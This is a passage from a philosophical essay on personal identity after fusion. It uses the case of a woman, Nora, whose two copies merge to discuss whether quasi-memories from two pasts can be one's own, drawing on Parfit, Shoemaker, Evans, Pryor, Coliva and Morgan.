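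But he may not be able to feel proud of the result now. Ruth heard that she had won, not a list of numbers that she then had to evaluate. Sam recalls that this was wonderful news, but it no longer seems wonderful to him when he goes over the scene. A holist could say that this is what has been lost. For Ruth, remembering that night included feeling some of the pride again, whereas Sam remembers only that the pride was there.

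But Ruth could have lost this without fusing with anyone. Suppose she had drifted away from politics and, by seventy, no longer cared which party won. She would still remember winning the seat, though she might feel nothing about it. If a change of attitude were enough to turn Sam's memory into a different one, it would do the same to hers, and people would lose memories whenever they changed their minds about what mattered.

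Some recent accounts of ordinary memory make this kind of change look normal. Bensusan, in *Memory assemblages and the content of what is retained*, argues that what we recall depends partly on things added after the event. The dissertation *Reconstructing Memory* argues that remembering rebuilds a past event from incomplete sensory traces, and that no single stored representation preserves the whole content over time. If either view is right, holists cannot require a memory to stay exactly the same, because ordinary memories would fail that test too. They can still say that fusion changes memories more, and more suddenly, than ordinary life does.

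Sam and the older Ruth also differ in how they lost interest. Ruth might be able to explain that the party broke a promise about housing, or that she fell out with her local branch. Sam knows that fusion removed his loyalty, but nothing Ruth or Miles thought or did gave either of them a reason to become indifferent. On an account like Slors's, this leaves a gap in the story of Sam's political opinions, but not in the story of election night, which still follows the campaign and comes before Ruth's first council meeting.

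Sam also understands much more than Jane would if surgeons had copied only election night into her brain. Jane would remember only a gym, a number and a man in tears. Sam remembers the doors Ruth knocked on, her defeat four years earlier and her father taking her to meetings when she was a girl, so he can understand why winning meant so much to her. But he doesn't share her attachment to the party or her wish to see it win again.

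A more serious change would occur if Sam's present attitudes altered what he seemed to remember. Suppose that Miles's loyalty was stronger than Ruth's, so that Sam is mildly Conservative and now regrets the result. He can still remember accurately that Ruth was delighted. But if he comes to recall a sinking feeling when the official read out the figures, he is recalling something that nobody felt, because Ruth was delighted and Miles wasn't there. Parfit's definition can allow Sam's memory to become less vivid or less complete, since Ruth did hear those figures in that gym, but it can't allow the sinking feeling.

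## Can the successor say "I did that" of both pasts?

The merged Nora recalls sitting at a concert at noon on Thursday, and she also recalls swimming at noon on Thursday. Both recollections are accurate. But if she says "I did that" of both, she seems to put one woman in two places at once:

1. The merged Nora is the woman who was at the concert.
2. The merged Nora is the woman who was swimming.
3. So the woman at the concert is the woman who was swimming.
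4. But at noon one of these women was in Lisbon and the other was in Oslo, and nobody can be in two cities at once.

The third line follows because identity is transitive. If the concert-goer is the merged Nora, and the merged Nora is the swimmer, then the concert-goer is the swimmer. But the swimmer was wet at noon and the concert-goer was dry, which contradicts Leibniz's Law, the principle that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical with it. Shoemaker ran into the problem when he considered worlds in which M-type causal chains branch. If all M-connected mental states belonged to one person, that person could be in two places and have two total mental states at the same time. He called this "unattractive" and looked for a way to avoid it.

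The fourth line is less secure than it looks. Demarest (2016), in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, argues that contradictory properties at a time are not enough to show that two descendants of one person are distinct. Time travel suggests why someone might think so. A woman who goes back to watch her own graduation is on the stage and in the audience at the same moment, yet she is one person. Her two locations don't clash in her personal time, the time her own watch would measure, because she is on the stage at twenty-two and in the audience at fifty. Demarest argues that personal time doesn't rescue the usual explanation of why the descendants are distinct. If Demarest is right, anyone who counts two Noras on Thursday needs a better reason than that one is in Lisbon and the other in Oslo.

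### Being neither woman, or only one

One solution is to deny that the merged Nora is either woman. She weakly remembers the concert and the swim, because M-type chains connect her to both, but she did neither. This fits the non-branching conditions that Shoemaker and Parfit proposed, since two lines of continuity lead to the merged Nora.

Pruss (2018), in *Causation and memory theories of personal identity*, calls the corresponding view of fusion "End", because the original people cease to exist and a new person begins. He thinks it is a bad choice for anyone who explains identity by memory, since they would have to say that fission also ends a life. Suppose a surgeon backs up an unconscious patient's brain onto a hard drive, and a thief steals the drive and loads the data into a blank brain grown in a laboratory. The patient has divided, so on this view the thief has killed her without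 affecting her in any way, which Pruss finds absurd.

Parfit would deny that the thief had killed anyone. He wrote that a person may lose her identity by multiplying, and that to treat this as death is "to confuse nought with two". The patient on the operating table will wake up with her memories and plans whatever the thief does. This is a good reply if identity matters as little as Parfit thought. Someone who thinks that ceasing to exist is always serious will still want to know how the thief could cause it from another building.

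Another possibility is that the merged Nora is one of the two women and we can't tell which. Roderick Chisholm took a similar view of fission, holding that a person who divides might go on as one of the two resulting people but could not be both. Pruss objects that this requires a fact about identity beyond any facts about memories, brains or bodies, which theories based on those things are meant to avoid. The objection is strong in Nora's case, where the two streams contributed equally, but has no force where one stream is much larger, as in the blood transfusion.

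Shoemaker's principle for fusion doesn't require us to choose between the two women. Under this principle, someone who quasi-remembers an act from the inside is the person who did it *if anyone now alive is*. So the merged Nora is the swimmer if anyone alive is, and she is the concert-goer if anyone alive is. Both conditionals can be true even if no one now alive is either woman. The principle implies that nobody else has a better claim to the swim, but not that the merged Nora swam.

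Even this holds only if no one else has a claim to either past. Shoemaker used the transfusion to show where the principle fails, since the man who repaired the bicycle is still alive and is not the patient. Nora's case would be similar if the machine had copied Oslo Nora's memories into Lisbon Nora and left Oslo Nora to carry on with her life. Lisbon Nora would then recall both weeks from the inside, but Oslo Nora could truthfully say that one of them was hers.

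### One woman with two bodies

The man who hands in Parfit's exam paper can say "I did that" of both calculations, because both streams of consciousness were his. If the same is true of Nora, she was both at the concert and in the pool, and the fourth line of the argument is false.

Parfit thought that division into two bodies went "over the borderline". He did not find the one-person description absurd, but he thought it would be intolerable to deny that the two were different people once they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other. He also considered saying that two people might together make up a third, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. He then asked whether a duel between the two would involve three people, and whether a single death would be both a murder and a suicide. Nora's video call raises a milder form of the problem. On the one-person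 view, she insulted herself on Wednesday and found out by hearing the words over a video link, which is not how people usually learn that they have insulted themselves.

Pruss objects on different grounds that the number of people on Thursday would depend on what happened on Friday. If merging makes it true that there was one woman all along, then a power cut that prevented the merger on Friday morning would make it true that there had been two. More strangely, two strangers, Brown and Smith, could decide to fuse and so ensure that they had always been one man, who would then exist because of his own decision. Pruss thinks no individual can be self-made in this way.

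This seems decisive against calling Brown and Smith one person. It may not apply to the two Noras, because they came from one woman. We could say that Nora had two bodies from Monday onwards, whether or not they later merged. But then the two women would still be one person even if the machine had broken down and they had spent the next forty years in different countries with different families. Parfit thought this intolerable.

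Parfit's description of the exam also depends partly on the future, since one of his reasons for counting a single person was that the mind soon reunited. He can accept this because he thinks the number of people is partly a matter of how we choose to describe what happened, and a later event can give us a reason to prefer one description without changing what either hand wrote. Anyone who thinks there must have been a definite number of Noras at noon on Thursday can't give that answer.

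### Having more than one past

One can also accept that the merged Nora was both women but deny that the two were the same woman. Nichole Smith, a reader who replied to Pruss, imagined John and Mark fusing into a man called Mohn. She argued that if John's friend asked where John was, it would make sense to point to Mohn, and concluded that Mohn was both John and Mark. Pruss answered that John and Mark would then be identical unless she gave up the transitivity of identity. She was willing to do so, at least for persons. A. N. Prior had defended a related view of fission, on which both offshoots are identical with the original person but not with each other.

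Denying that identity is transitive has a serious drawback. When we call two things identical, we partly mean that we can substitute one for the other in any truth about them, and transitivity follows from that. A relation that isn't transitive may be important, but it's hard to see why we should call it identity.

A more modest version keeps the logic of identity and reinterprets the word "was". An example in Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* (2018) suggests how this might work. Mitty, a suburban man, daydreams about fighting crime, and each night he gets out of bed and actually fights it. At night he remembers his days and his earlier nights, but by day he remembers nothing of the nights. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. He argues that memory connects a person to a past self only from the later self's point of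 view, while anticipation and intention connect a person to a future self from the earlier self's point of view. Since identity runs in both directions, he looks for a way to understand these judgments without denying that.

If "was" works like this, the merged Nora can say "I was swimming" because she is connected to the swimmer, and "I was at the concert" because she is connected to the concert-goer. This doesn't make the swimmer and the concert-goer the same person, just as sharing a daughter doesn't make two parents the same person. She still can't say that she listened to the concert while swimming, since nobody did.

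Parfit gets a similar result by replacing "I" with talk of past selves. After a division, he wrote, two people can share a past self without being the same self. After a merger, one person can likewise have two past selves. Being someone's past self is a matter of degree, so the transfusion patient, who has only a few of the donor's recollections, might call the donor "hardly one of my past selves". Both Noras would be very close to their successor.

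This view is closer than it first seems to the view that the merged Nora is neither woman. On both views, there were two women on Thursday and there is one on Friday, who recalls both their lives from the inside. They differ over whether that connection justifies her saying "I" of those lives. By contrast, the view that one woman had two bodies and the view that the merged Nora is really just one of the two women each add a claim about Thursday that her recollections don't support.

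### "Someone, probably I, did that"

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, thought that memory itself settles the question. He wrote that he remembered not only that something was done but that it was done by him, the person who now remembers it. Parfit considered the last part an assumption, not part of the recollection, though he granted that some memories come simply as the belief "I did that". If he knew that he could quasi-remember other people's experiences, these beliefs would take a more guarded form, "Someone—probably I—did that", and he might have to work out who it was.

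Parfit imagines asking one of the two people who result from a division whether he has heard a piece of music before. He might answer that he is sure he quasi-remembers hearing it but isn't sure whether he or the original person heard it.

"Probably" suits a person who occasionally inherits someone else's memories and doesn't know which ones they are. It suits the merged Nora less well, because she may already know that one woman went to the concert, that the other swam, and that both streams led to her. Investigating Thursday further wouldn't tell her anything more about whether *she* did those things. Instead of "probably I", she might say "one of the women I come from".

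Shoemaker found it awkward to say that each of two offshoots remembers *doing* what one original person did, because this implies that each of them did it. He suggested saying instead that each remembers the action "from the inside". The merged Nora can say this about both the concert and the swim, whichever account of identity is correct.

A person may also mean something other than identity when she calls a past her own. She may mean that she recalls it from its subject's point of view, that she feels proud or ashamed of it, or that she has to answer for it. None of these obviously requires one woman to have been in two cities.

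### Two points of view

In *Self to Self* (1996), David Velleman distinguishes the subject a person imagines being from the person doing the imagining. A dentist who imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz pictures the battlefield as Napoleon saw it, and within that scene "I" means Napoleon. But the dentist isn't imagining that a dentist commanded the French army, and he doesn't have to believe that he is Napoleon.

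The same distinction applies to quasi-memory. When the merged Nora recalls thinking "I'm getting cold", the "I" in that thought referred to the swimmer, though the woman recalling it may be warm in bed. When she recalls thinking "I can't see the stage", the "I" referred to the concert-goer. She can take up both points of view without supposing that either earlier woman had both thoughts, so in this sense both pasts can be hers.

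This is a fairly weak sense of ownership, since the dentist can also take up Napoleon's point of view. The merged Nora's advantage is that the swimmer's experience caused her recollection, whereas the dentist has to choose whose battle to imagine.

A recollection may also *feel* like one's own. Klein and Nichols propose that one component of memory supplies the content and another the sense that the past was mine. If so, the merged Nora could recall the weeks in Lisbon and Oslo but feel that only the Lisbon week was hers. That wouldn't make her Lisbon Nora, just as feeling that both weeks were hers, which is also possible, wouldn't make the two women one person.

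### Remorse and pride

Shoemaker thought that people can properly feel remorse, and a central kind of pride, only about what they themselves did. If so, it seems the merged Nora can't properly feel either about an act on Thursday unless she is identical with the woman who did it. But he doubted that this link between the feelings and identity would hold in a world where people often divided. Suppose he recalled a cruel act from the inside and then learned that, because of fission, someone else recalled it too. He found it incredible that this discovery would remove all his tendency to feel remorse. He also didn't think he would have to stop being proud of an act just because he was one of several offshoots of the person who did it.

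He concluded that either the concept of a person or concepts such as pride and remorse would change significantly in such a world. Whatever people could weakly remember would matter to them in the special way that their own pasts now matter. He was writing about fission, but his remarks seem to apply to a merger too. If the merged Nora recalls the impulse to say something cutting, the choice of words and the satisfaction of saying them, it would be odd for her to regard the insult only as an unfortunate event in another woman's life.

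Sider considers a test of identity based on this kind of feeling. Agent-regret, a term he takes from Bernard Williams, is the regret people feel about what they themselves did, as opposed to being sorry that it happened. Under this test, agent-regret is appropriate only if the person who feels it committed the act. Nighttime Mitty can feel agent-regret about what Daytime Mitty did wrong, which supports the judgment that he was Daytime Mitty.

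The test raises the original problem again when applied to the merged Nora. Suppose she can appropriately regret both what the swimmer did at noon and what the concert-goer did at noon. Then, by the test, she did both, and if doing an act means being identical with whoever did it, she was in two places at once. Either her regret about one of the acts is misplaced, or the test doesn't work after a merger, or "she did it" doesn't require identity. Nothing about the recollections would justify regretting one act and not the other, so one of the last two options seems better.

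Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, describes another way people make a past their own. In what she calls strong identification, a person "borrows" feeling from an earlier part of her life. A struggling car salesman remembers the play that won his home town its first championship, and it reminds him that he is more than a man who keeps missing his sales targets. The memory can do this even if he gets the colour of the shirts wrong. But if he learns that his team lost, or that his own part in the win was trivial, he may be crushed, because he had tied his fortunes to those of a past person and was mistaken about what those fortunes were.

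The merged Nora could draw on both pasts in this way. If the swimmer had managed fifty lengths without stopping, her successor might remember it before a difficult meeting and feel braver. She wouldn't be mistaken about the swim or about how she came to remember it. The transfusion patient who felt proud of repairing the bicycle would be less justified, because the man who repaired it is still alive and can be proud of it himself.

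For Schechtman, a shared practice limits which pasts a person can make their own by strongly identifying with them. Without such limits, someone who was proud enough of the Battle of Hastings could become William the Conqueror. At present we follow a human being from childhood to death, though she allows that technology might change this. The practice doesn't clearly settle the case of the merged Nora, because both of her past bodies have a claim to be part of her history. We therefore can't use it to show that her pride in both pasts is a mistake, or to establish that she swam.

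### Answering for both pasts

People can be held responsible for an act without remembering it or feeling anything about it. As Schechtman notes, someone can be prosecuted for a crime she has forgotten, and money from bonds she bought years ago is hers even if she doesn't remember buying them. A merged successor might inherit obligations and benefits in the same way. Parfit suggested that, as with quasi-memory, we could call someone "q-responsible" for an act without implying that she is the person who did it.

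Debts are the easiest case. When two companies merge, the new company normally has to pay what each of the old ones owed, and nobody needs to decide whether it is identical with either. If each Nora had borrowed money on Tuesday, it seems reasonable to expect their successor to repay both lenders, since otherwise people could escape their debts by merging.

Punishment is harder. Smith, in her exchange with Pruss, supposed that John had killed someone before he fused with Mark, who was innocent. She thought that Mohn would be to blame, because the fusion shouldn't let John off. But imprisoning Mohn would also imprison Mark's only successor. Mohn can recall planning the murder, but also a whole life in which he planned no such thing. A court that treated him exactly like John would ignore the half of his past that came from Mark. It would have a better case for making him compensate the victim's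 family, because it wouldn't have to decide that he deserved to suffer.

The insult is a smaller matter, but the merged Nora may feel that she owes an apology, and oddly, only she could accept it. She can feel this without believing that Lisbon Nora expected the merge. When Lisbon Nora made the remark on Wednesday, she might not have known that she would merge on Friday and later remember how it felt to hear it. Sider points out that the relations that make us responsible for the past may differ from those that give us reason to care about the future.

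Answering for two pasts can also be harder than answering for one. Suppose Lisbon Nora had promised to attend a friend's wedding in Lisbon on Saturday, and Oslo Nora had promised to look after a neighbour's children in Oslo on the same day. Both promises were reasonable at the time. The merged Nora can accept that both bind her, but she can keep only one, and she will have to explain herself to whoever she lets down.

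## Can an accurate recollection be wrong about whose past it was?

The merged Nora has two recollections of the insult on Wednesday's video call. In one, she is in Lisbon, choosing the words and saying them to a face on a screen. In the other, she is in Oslo, hearing the same words from a woman who looks just like her. Both recollections could be accurate in every detail, and she could still be wrong when she says "I insulted her" or "she insulted me". Philosophers call this an error through misidentification, in which a person knows that someone did or felt something but is wrong about who it was.

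### Mistakes about who and mistakes about what

Wright (2012) explains in *Reflections on François Recanati’s ‘Immunity to error through misidentification’* that a judgement of the form "a is F" picks out a subject and describes it, and either part can be wrong. If I say that John is shouting, the man may be singing, or he may not be John.

Shoemaker compared two reports from memory, "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached" and "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The first report could be false even if his memory is accurate, because the man he remembers might only have looked and sounded like John. He might have mistaken the man for John at the time, or decided later, from what he remembered, that it must have been John. The second report could also be false if he misremembers what happened. But it seems that he couldn't have a full and accurate memory of shouting and be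 wrong only in thinking that he was the one who shouted. In this respect the second report is immune to error through misidentification.

This immunity depends on how he knew at the time who did it, so using the word "I" does not guarantee it. If he says "I blushed" because he remembers seeing a man blush in a mirror, the man may have been his double. Shoemaker held that memory preserves the immunity if he couldn't have been wrong at the time about who was shouting. The immunity can also cover only part of a report. In "I saw John yesterday", it covers "I" but not "John", since he may have seen John's twin.

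Shoemaker argued that memory has this immunity only because people remember nothing but what they themselves were aware of. Without that condition, someone could quasi-remember shouting, from the inside and in full detail, when somebody else had shouted. The same is true of pains, thoughts and decisions. Even a remembered sequence of actions might combine what different people did. Suppose a man locks a door while quasi-remembering switching off the lights a moment earlier, when someone else had switched them off. Anyone who later quasi-remembers that moment will recall switching off the lights and then locking the door, though no one person did both.

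How much this matters for ordinary memory depends on what kind of immunity we want. An action that I weakly remember from the inside can fail to be mine only if the M-type causal chain leading to my recollection has branched. Since these chains don't branch in the actual world, Shoemaker concluded that our judgements have *de facto* immunity. They would have *logical* immunity only if the error were impossible in every world, and he thought branching makes it possible. Morgan (2024), in *Memory without identity*, compares de facto immunity to the Moon's immunity to the spread of Covid-19. The disease doesn't spread there, but nothing about the Moon rules it out.

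The error that branching allows differs from ordinary mistakes about who did something. A person who wrongly says "John saw a canary" has mistaken someone for John, either then or since. But if I quasi-remember seeing a canary and wrongly think that I saw it, my mistake, as Shoemaker says, is to believe that the causal chain hasn't branched. Nobody needs to have made a mistake when the bird appeared, and I haven't relied on the looks of the person who saw it. Lisbon Nora knew on Wednesday who was speaking, and any confusion about it began with the merger on Friday.

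### The insult from both sides

The possible errors are easiest to see in a version of the story where there is no doubt who the later woman is. Suppose that on Friday, instead of merging the two women, the machine copies Lisbon Nora's recollection of the call over Oslo Nora's own while Oslo Nora sleeps, and nobody tells her. She wakes up recalling the impulse to say something cutting, the words and the satisfaction of saying them, and she says "I insulted her". Her recollection is accurate, but she has taken another woman's act for her own because she recalls it from the inside.

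Now suppose the machine copies in the other direction. Lisbon Nora wakes up recalling a woman on a screen who made a cruel remark, and how much it hurt. She says, "She insulted me." But the woman on the screen was Lisbon Nora herself. She has failed to recognise her own act because she recalls it from the outside, and she has taken Oslo Nora's hurt for her own.

Failing to recognise oneself from the outside is less puzzling, because it involves recognising a person by her appearance, as with the man in the mirror. Shoemaker noted that the opposite mistake is also possible, since the lookalike someone quasi-remembers may really be her twin. Ordinary people also sometimes picture scenes from their own past as an onlooker would have seen them. The chapter *Immunity to Error through Misidentification* argues that neither these "observer memories" nor quasi-memory undermines the immunity of memory.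 But an ordinary observer memory is still a memory of the person's own experience, whereas Lisbon Nora's view of the screen came from Oslo Nora.

### Would it be knowledge of someone else's past?

Gareth Evans argued in reply to Shoemaker, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), that an apparent memory of insulting someone is necessarily an apparent memory of *oneself* insulting someone. We can define quasi-memory so that it leaves open whose past is involved, but the definition doesn't change what the person seems to remember. On this view, the machine gives Oslo Nora an illusion about her own past, not knowledge of Lisbon Nora's. If she learns that she didn't make the remark but still concludes that somebody did, she is taking what Evans called a "shot in the dark".

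Parfit would reject Evans's premise, because he thought that a person could have the recollection without believing "this was me." Once Jane knew about the surgery, she could treat her recollections of Venice as information about Paul. The remaining dispute is over whether, before she knew, they gave her any reason to believe that *someone* had seen the square.

The same question arises without surgery. Suppose again that Ben dropped the jug, and that Anna seems to remember dropping it only because she has heard the story so often. She is right that someone dropped it but wrong about who, so this looks like an everyday error through misidentification. Defenders of immunity can answer that when her family corrects her, she takes their word that it was Ben but doesn't begin to remember him dropping it. Her recollection hasn't become a memory of somebody or other dropping a jug, and her belief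 that somebody did rests on what people have told her.

A more radical criticism rejects an assumption that Evans shared with Parfit, that information from one person's past could turn up in another person's apparent memories. In such a case, the critics say, we find only a false claim about one's own past that surprisingly matches somebody else's. Information has to be something a person could learn from, and fingerprints, for example, identified nobody until people knew how to compare them. So we have to check Oslo Nora's claims against other evidence before we can say that she has information from Lisbon Nora and ask whose past it concerns. What Oslo Nora knows will then depend on those checks, whereas memory gives people knowledge of the past directly. If there were enough matches, we might also doubt that there were ever two people.

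The critics are right to warn against assuming the answer in the description of the case. But Shoemaker needs only a causal dependence to describe the case, and that dependence exists whether or not anyone has checked it. If Lisbon Nora had chosen different words, Oslo Nora would now recall different words. In the same way, a fingerprint on a glass depended on whose finger had touched it long before anyone could read fingerprints. The critics have a stronger point about knowledge, because Oslo Nora can't use the dependence if she doesn't know about it.

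### Two kinds of misidentification

The philosopher James Pryor distinguished two mistakes that people had called by one name. In *de re* misidentification, I know something about a particular individual and mistake that individual for another. The man who sees his double blush in the mirror makes this mistake. In which-object misidentification, also called wh-misidentification, I know that something has a certain feature but am wrong about which thing has it. Pryor's example is a person who smells a skunk in the garden, sees an animal and concludes "That is a skunk in my garden". The animal is not a skunk, and the real one is hiding behind it. The smell was still a good reason to believe there was a skunk in the garden.

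Shoemaker had defined misidentification more narrowly. He imagined hearing Jones say "You are a fool" and wrongly thinking that Jones was speaking to him. Shoemaker didn't count this as misidentification because he would know only that Jones had called someone a fool, and he wouldn't have mistaken any particular person for himself. By Pryor's standard, it does look like a which-object mistake. Oslo Nora would make the same mistake if Lisbon Nora had aimed her remark at the chair.

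The relation between Pryor's two kinds of misidentification is disputed. He claimed that a judgement immune to which-object misidentification is also immune to *de re* misidentification. *Which-Object Misidentification* points out that this doesn't fit well with the natural reading, on which no mistake belongs to both kinds, because a judgement might then be open to *de re* mistakes alone. The paper recommends widening the which-object kind to include the *de re* kind. Lafraire, in *Two Notions of (Mis)-Identification*, distinguishes Evans's notion of misidentification from Pryor's. If the two notions are different, a judgement might be immune in one sense but not in the other.

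Pryor thought that cases like Shoemaker's show that memory is not immune to which-object misidentification. On his view, Oslo Nora can have grounds for "Someone made that remark" even though "I made that remark" is false. But the person in the garden has two separate sources of evidence, so she can distrust her eyes and still trust her nose, whereas Oslo Nora has a single recollection. If it is wrong about who made the remark, she needs some reason to keep trusting it about the remark itself.

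### An assumption in the background

Coliva holds that only some first-person thoughts are immune to error through misidentification. As Morgan describes it, her account of memory agrees partly with Evans and partly with Shoemaker. A woman who remembers being in Scotland five years ago doesn't infer that she was there from the premise "I am the person from whose past this memory impression derives". If someone asked how she knew, she would say she remembered being there. Evans was therefore right that the identity is not among her grounds. But if she came to doubt the identity, she couldn't reasonably go on believing that she had been in Scotland. Coliva concludes that the identity is a *background presupposition*, which the woman's judgement depends on although she doesn't use it as evidence.

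Morgan illustrates the idea with an example from Wright, who looks out of the window and sees a jay in a crab apple tree. His belief that there is a jay depends on his eyes working, though he doesn't infer it from that premise. In the same way, a memory judgement could depend on an identity even if its grounds include no identification. Its immunity would then be only de facto. "I am in pain" would have logical immunity, because it doesn't depend on an identity even in the background.

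Buford uses Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity to answer McDowell's charge of circularity. Anna doesn't have to work out that she was the girl with the jug before she says "I dropped it". On Coliva's account, she may be taking that identity for granted, so her memory need not contain it from the start. The identity may hold because the causal chain hasn't branched. A defender of Shoemaker can then explain both why memory seems to tell us directly about ourselves and why it could fail to do so.

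Coliva's account also explains how Nora's position changes on Friday. On Wednesday evening, Lisbon Nora can take it for granted that her memories come from her own past. Once the merged Nora knows about the merger, she can no longer assume this about her memories of the week since Monday. To say "I insulted her", she now needs an argument that she was the woman who spoke, so the identity becomes one of her grounds for the claim.

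### Pains and itches

Morgan thinks that memory is logically immune and that both Coliva and Pryor are mistaken. He thinks Shoemaker's basic error was to suppose that a person could have a memory-like relation to somebody else's past. Morgan accepts that surgeons might one day graft one person's memory impression into another's brain, but he denies that this would be a case of misidentification.

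He argues that, by Coliva's test, any judgement that a thing has a feature depends on a hidden identity. I would withdraw such a judgement if I came to doubt that I had made it because *that* thing had the feature. So by this test even "I am in pain" depends on an identity, although Coliva treats it as logically immune.

Morgan suggests that the test goes wrong because the doubt brings new evidence. Suppose a stranger tells Oslo Nora, "You are not the person from whose past your memory derives." This gives her a reason to withdraw "I insulted her", but it also implies that there *is* a person from whose past the memory derives. If Oslo Nora concludes that somebody else made the remark, she is relying partly on the stranger, so her conclusion doesn't show what her original judgement depended on. Morgan compares her to someone who has accepted the Warren Commission's report on President Kennedy's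 assassination, and is then told by a critic she trusts that the person who shot Kennedy was a CIA agent. She stops believing that the killer was an unconnected nobody, but she now has the critic's testimony, in addition to the report, as evidence that exactly one person shot Kennedy.

The stranger could say more cautiously, "Perhaps this memory doesn't come from your past", which leaves open that it comes from no one's past. But then Oslo Nora has no reason to think that anyone made the remark. Morgan argues that her mistake is then no longer only about *who*, because she has lost her grounds for the rest of the judgement too.

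Morgan argues against Pryor using a case in which a man feels an itch, mistakes it for a pain and says "I am in pain". The itch exists only because someone else is in pain. In a version Morgan takes from Joel Smith, the other person presses a button whenever he is in pain, and the button causes the itch. Morgan assumes nobody would say the man has correctly detected a pain and is wrong only about whose it is.

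He had earlier argued that a person whose memory judgement is false can't use it to know that someone else had the experience, because knowledge doesn't come from falsehood. In *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, a defence of Pryor's notion, McGlynn (2020) challenged this with an example from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 67 people in a room that contains 66, and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He seems to know this, although he inferred it from a false belief.

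Morgan no longer relies on that principle. He now argues that anything that makes quasi-memory look like misidentification could also be true of the itch. If Oslo Nora never has an apparent memory of an insult unless somebody really delivered one, she reliably detects insults, even if she is often wrong about who delivered them. Likewise, if the man never mistakes an itch for a pain unless somebody is in pain, he reliably detects pain. We can even suppose that they both know this about themselves. Morgan concludes that we can't say memory is open to misidentification unless we say the same about introspection.

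Morgan's comparison is more convincing before Oslo Nora learns about the machine than after. An itch caused by a button doesn't resemble the pain that led someone to press it, but Oslo Nora's recollection includes Lisbon Nora's words, tone and motive, which is the sort of correspondence Shoemaker required. Morgan can reply that he is asking what her original judgement depended on, and that she made it before she knew about the machine. That defends his claim about immunity, but she can still use the recollection later to learn what Lisbon Nora did.

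Morgan also sees a consequence for what a self is. Philosophers who deny that memory is logically immune usually say the same about bodily judgements such as "My legs are crossed", while accepting that "I am in pain" is immune. This difference might suggest that the self is a purely mental thing. Coliva replies that this doesn't follow. Morgan agrees, but he thinks the difference would still need an explanation. He believes that judgements about one's past and one's body can be immune too, which would leave no difference to explain.

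### Who is "I"?

These arguments mostly assume that we know who "I" refers to. The usual rule is that "I" refers to whoever thinks the thought. Some philosophers accept Evans's view that memory presents the past as *mine*, but point out that a person can be the thinker of a thought in more than one way. She may be the person who is conscious of it, the person whose mental life gave it its content, or the person whose brain sustains it. Normally one person is all of these, so we don't have to decide which of them the rule means.

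After a merger, there may be more than one candidate for who "I" refers to. When the merged Nora recalls delivering the insult and thinks "I insulted her", she is conscious of the thought, but its content came from what Lisbon Nora did on Wednesday. If the machine built her brain from parts of two earlier brains, there may be no answer to whose brain sustains the thought. The rule for "I" developed among people who never merge, so it may not settle who "I" refers to here.

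Suppose that "I" refers to the woman whose experience gave the thought its content. Then "I insulted her" is about Lisbon Nora and "I was hurt" is about Oslo Nora. Both thoughts are true, and neither involves a misidentification. But the merged Nora can't safely combine them. If she infers that one woman both delivered the insult and was hurt by it, she has overlooked that "I" refers to a different woman in each premise.

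Suppose instead that "I" always refers to the merged Nora, and that she is Lisbon Nora. Then "I insulted her" is true and "I was hurt" is false. Shoemaker would call the false statement an error through misidentification, because Nora knows that a woman was hurt but is wrong about which one. Pryor would agree if Nora's recollection supports "Someone was hurt" by itself, and Coliva would attribute the error to a false presupposition. Evans and Morgan would say that Nora has a false belief about her own past without misidentifying anyone. If the merged Nora is Oslo Nora, the same disagreement arises over "I insulted her". If she is a new woman who was neither of them, both statements are false and the disagreement applies to both.

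If one woman with two bodies took part in the call, both statements are true, because she insulted herself. She could still make a mistake if she recalled the face on the Oslo screen and thought, "That wasn't me." None of the theories rules out this mistake, because she would be judging by what she saw.

It may also be that "I" doesn't refer to any one woman, because its reference is divided between the two Noras or fails altogether. The merged Nora's judgement would then be immune to error through misidentification, because to misidentify someone she would have to pick out one person and be wrong about her. This immunity would not come from her memory. She could avoid the difficulty by saying "Lisbon Nora insulted Oslo Nora", provided she could tell which of her recollections came from which city.

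## How could it tell which past a recollection came from?

People with ordinary memories rarely have to sort them like this, because each person has followed only one path through the world. Shoemaker argued that much of what we learn from memory depends on this. If Anna remembers a jug breaking, it broke near her while she was awake. In principle, we could work out which events she might remember from when she was conscious, where she was and how much of her surroundings she could observe. Any event she really remembers is among them, even if she can't name the place or the day.

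Shoemaker considered a man who remembers an explosion in front of his house, though he has seen many other houses exactly like it. If he remembers only finding himself outside, seeing the blast and waking up in hospital, he may well be wrong about which house it was. If he instead remembers walking home from work, seeing the blast and going indoors to his family, he could be wrong about the house only if his family, workplace and route home had duplicates too. We can be confident that no such duplicates exist anywhere he has been.

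Match-only quasi-memory doesn't give anyone this assurance. Shoemaker concluded that, however reliable it was, someone might learn from it that an explosion once happened near a house of a certain type, but not that this was the same house as one in another of her recollections.

### Sequences from more than one life

If someone accurately remembers doing one thing and then another, it makes no sense to ask whether the same person did both, but the question does make sense for quasi-memories. In the earlier example, a man (call him Alan) locks a door while quasi-remembering someone else's act of switching off the lights. At that moment, he knows both acts from the inside. If Beth later quasi-remembers that moment, she recalls doing both.

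Beth's quasi-memory is accurate because it matches a state of mind that was knowledge. Her only mistake would be to believe that one person did both things. The argument also applies to events that people merely watch, so quasi-remembering two events in succession doesn't show that they happened near each other. The two halves of the stone's journey down the hill could therefore involve different stones.

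In a footnote, Shoemaker considered a way to sort such recollections. A person could start with those that fit her present experience. If she quasi-remembers seeing a room a moment ago, and it was just like the one she sees now, she could assume that she was the one who saw it. She could then look for a recollection that leads up to that one, and work backwards through her life.

Shoemaker doubted that she could justify even the first step, because the room she recalls might be a duplicate somewhere else. She can't reply that duplicates are improbable, because to know how rare they are, she would already need a way to tell whether a room was the same one she had seen before, which is what she is trying to establish. This objection is strong if her recollections could have come from anywhere, but much weaker if she knows that they came from two women in two cities.

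### What a causal chain adds

Requiring an M-type causal chain greatly reduces the number of possible sources. The merged Nora's recollections can only come from Nora's life before Monday, from the days in Lisbon or Oslo, or from her own life since Friday.

But the causal chain is not part of what she recalls. Shoemaker pointed out that when we remember an action, our remembering it is not part of what we remember, and neither is the fact that the chain hasn't branched. The merged Nora could go over the concert in her mind for hours without discovering how the recollection reached her. She has to work this out from the details of the concert or from evidence outside her mind.

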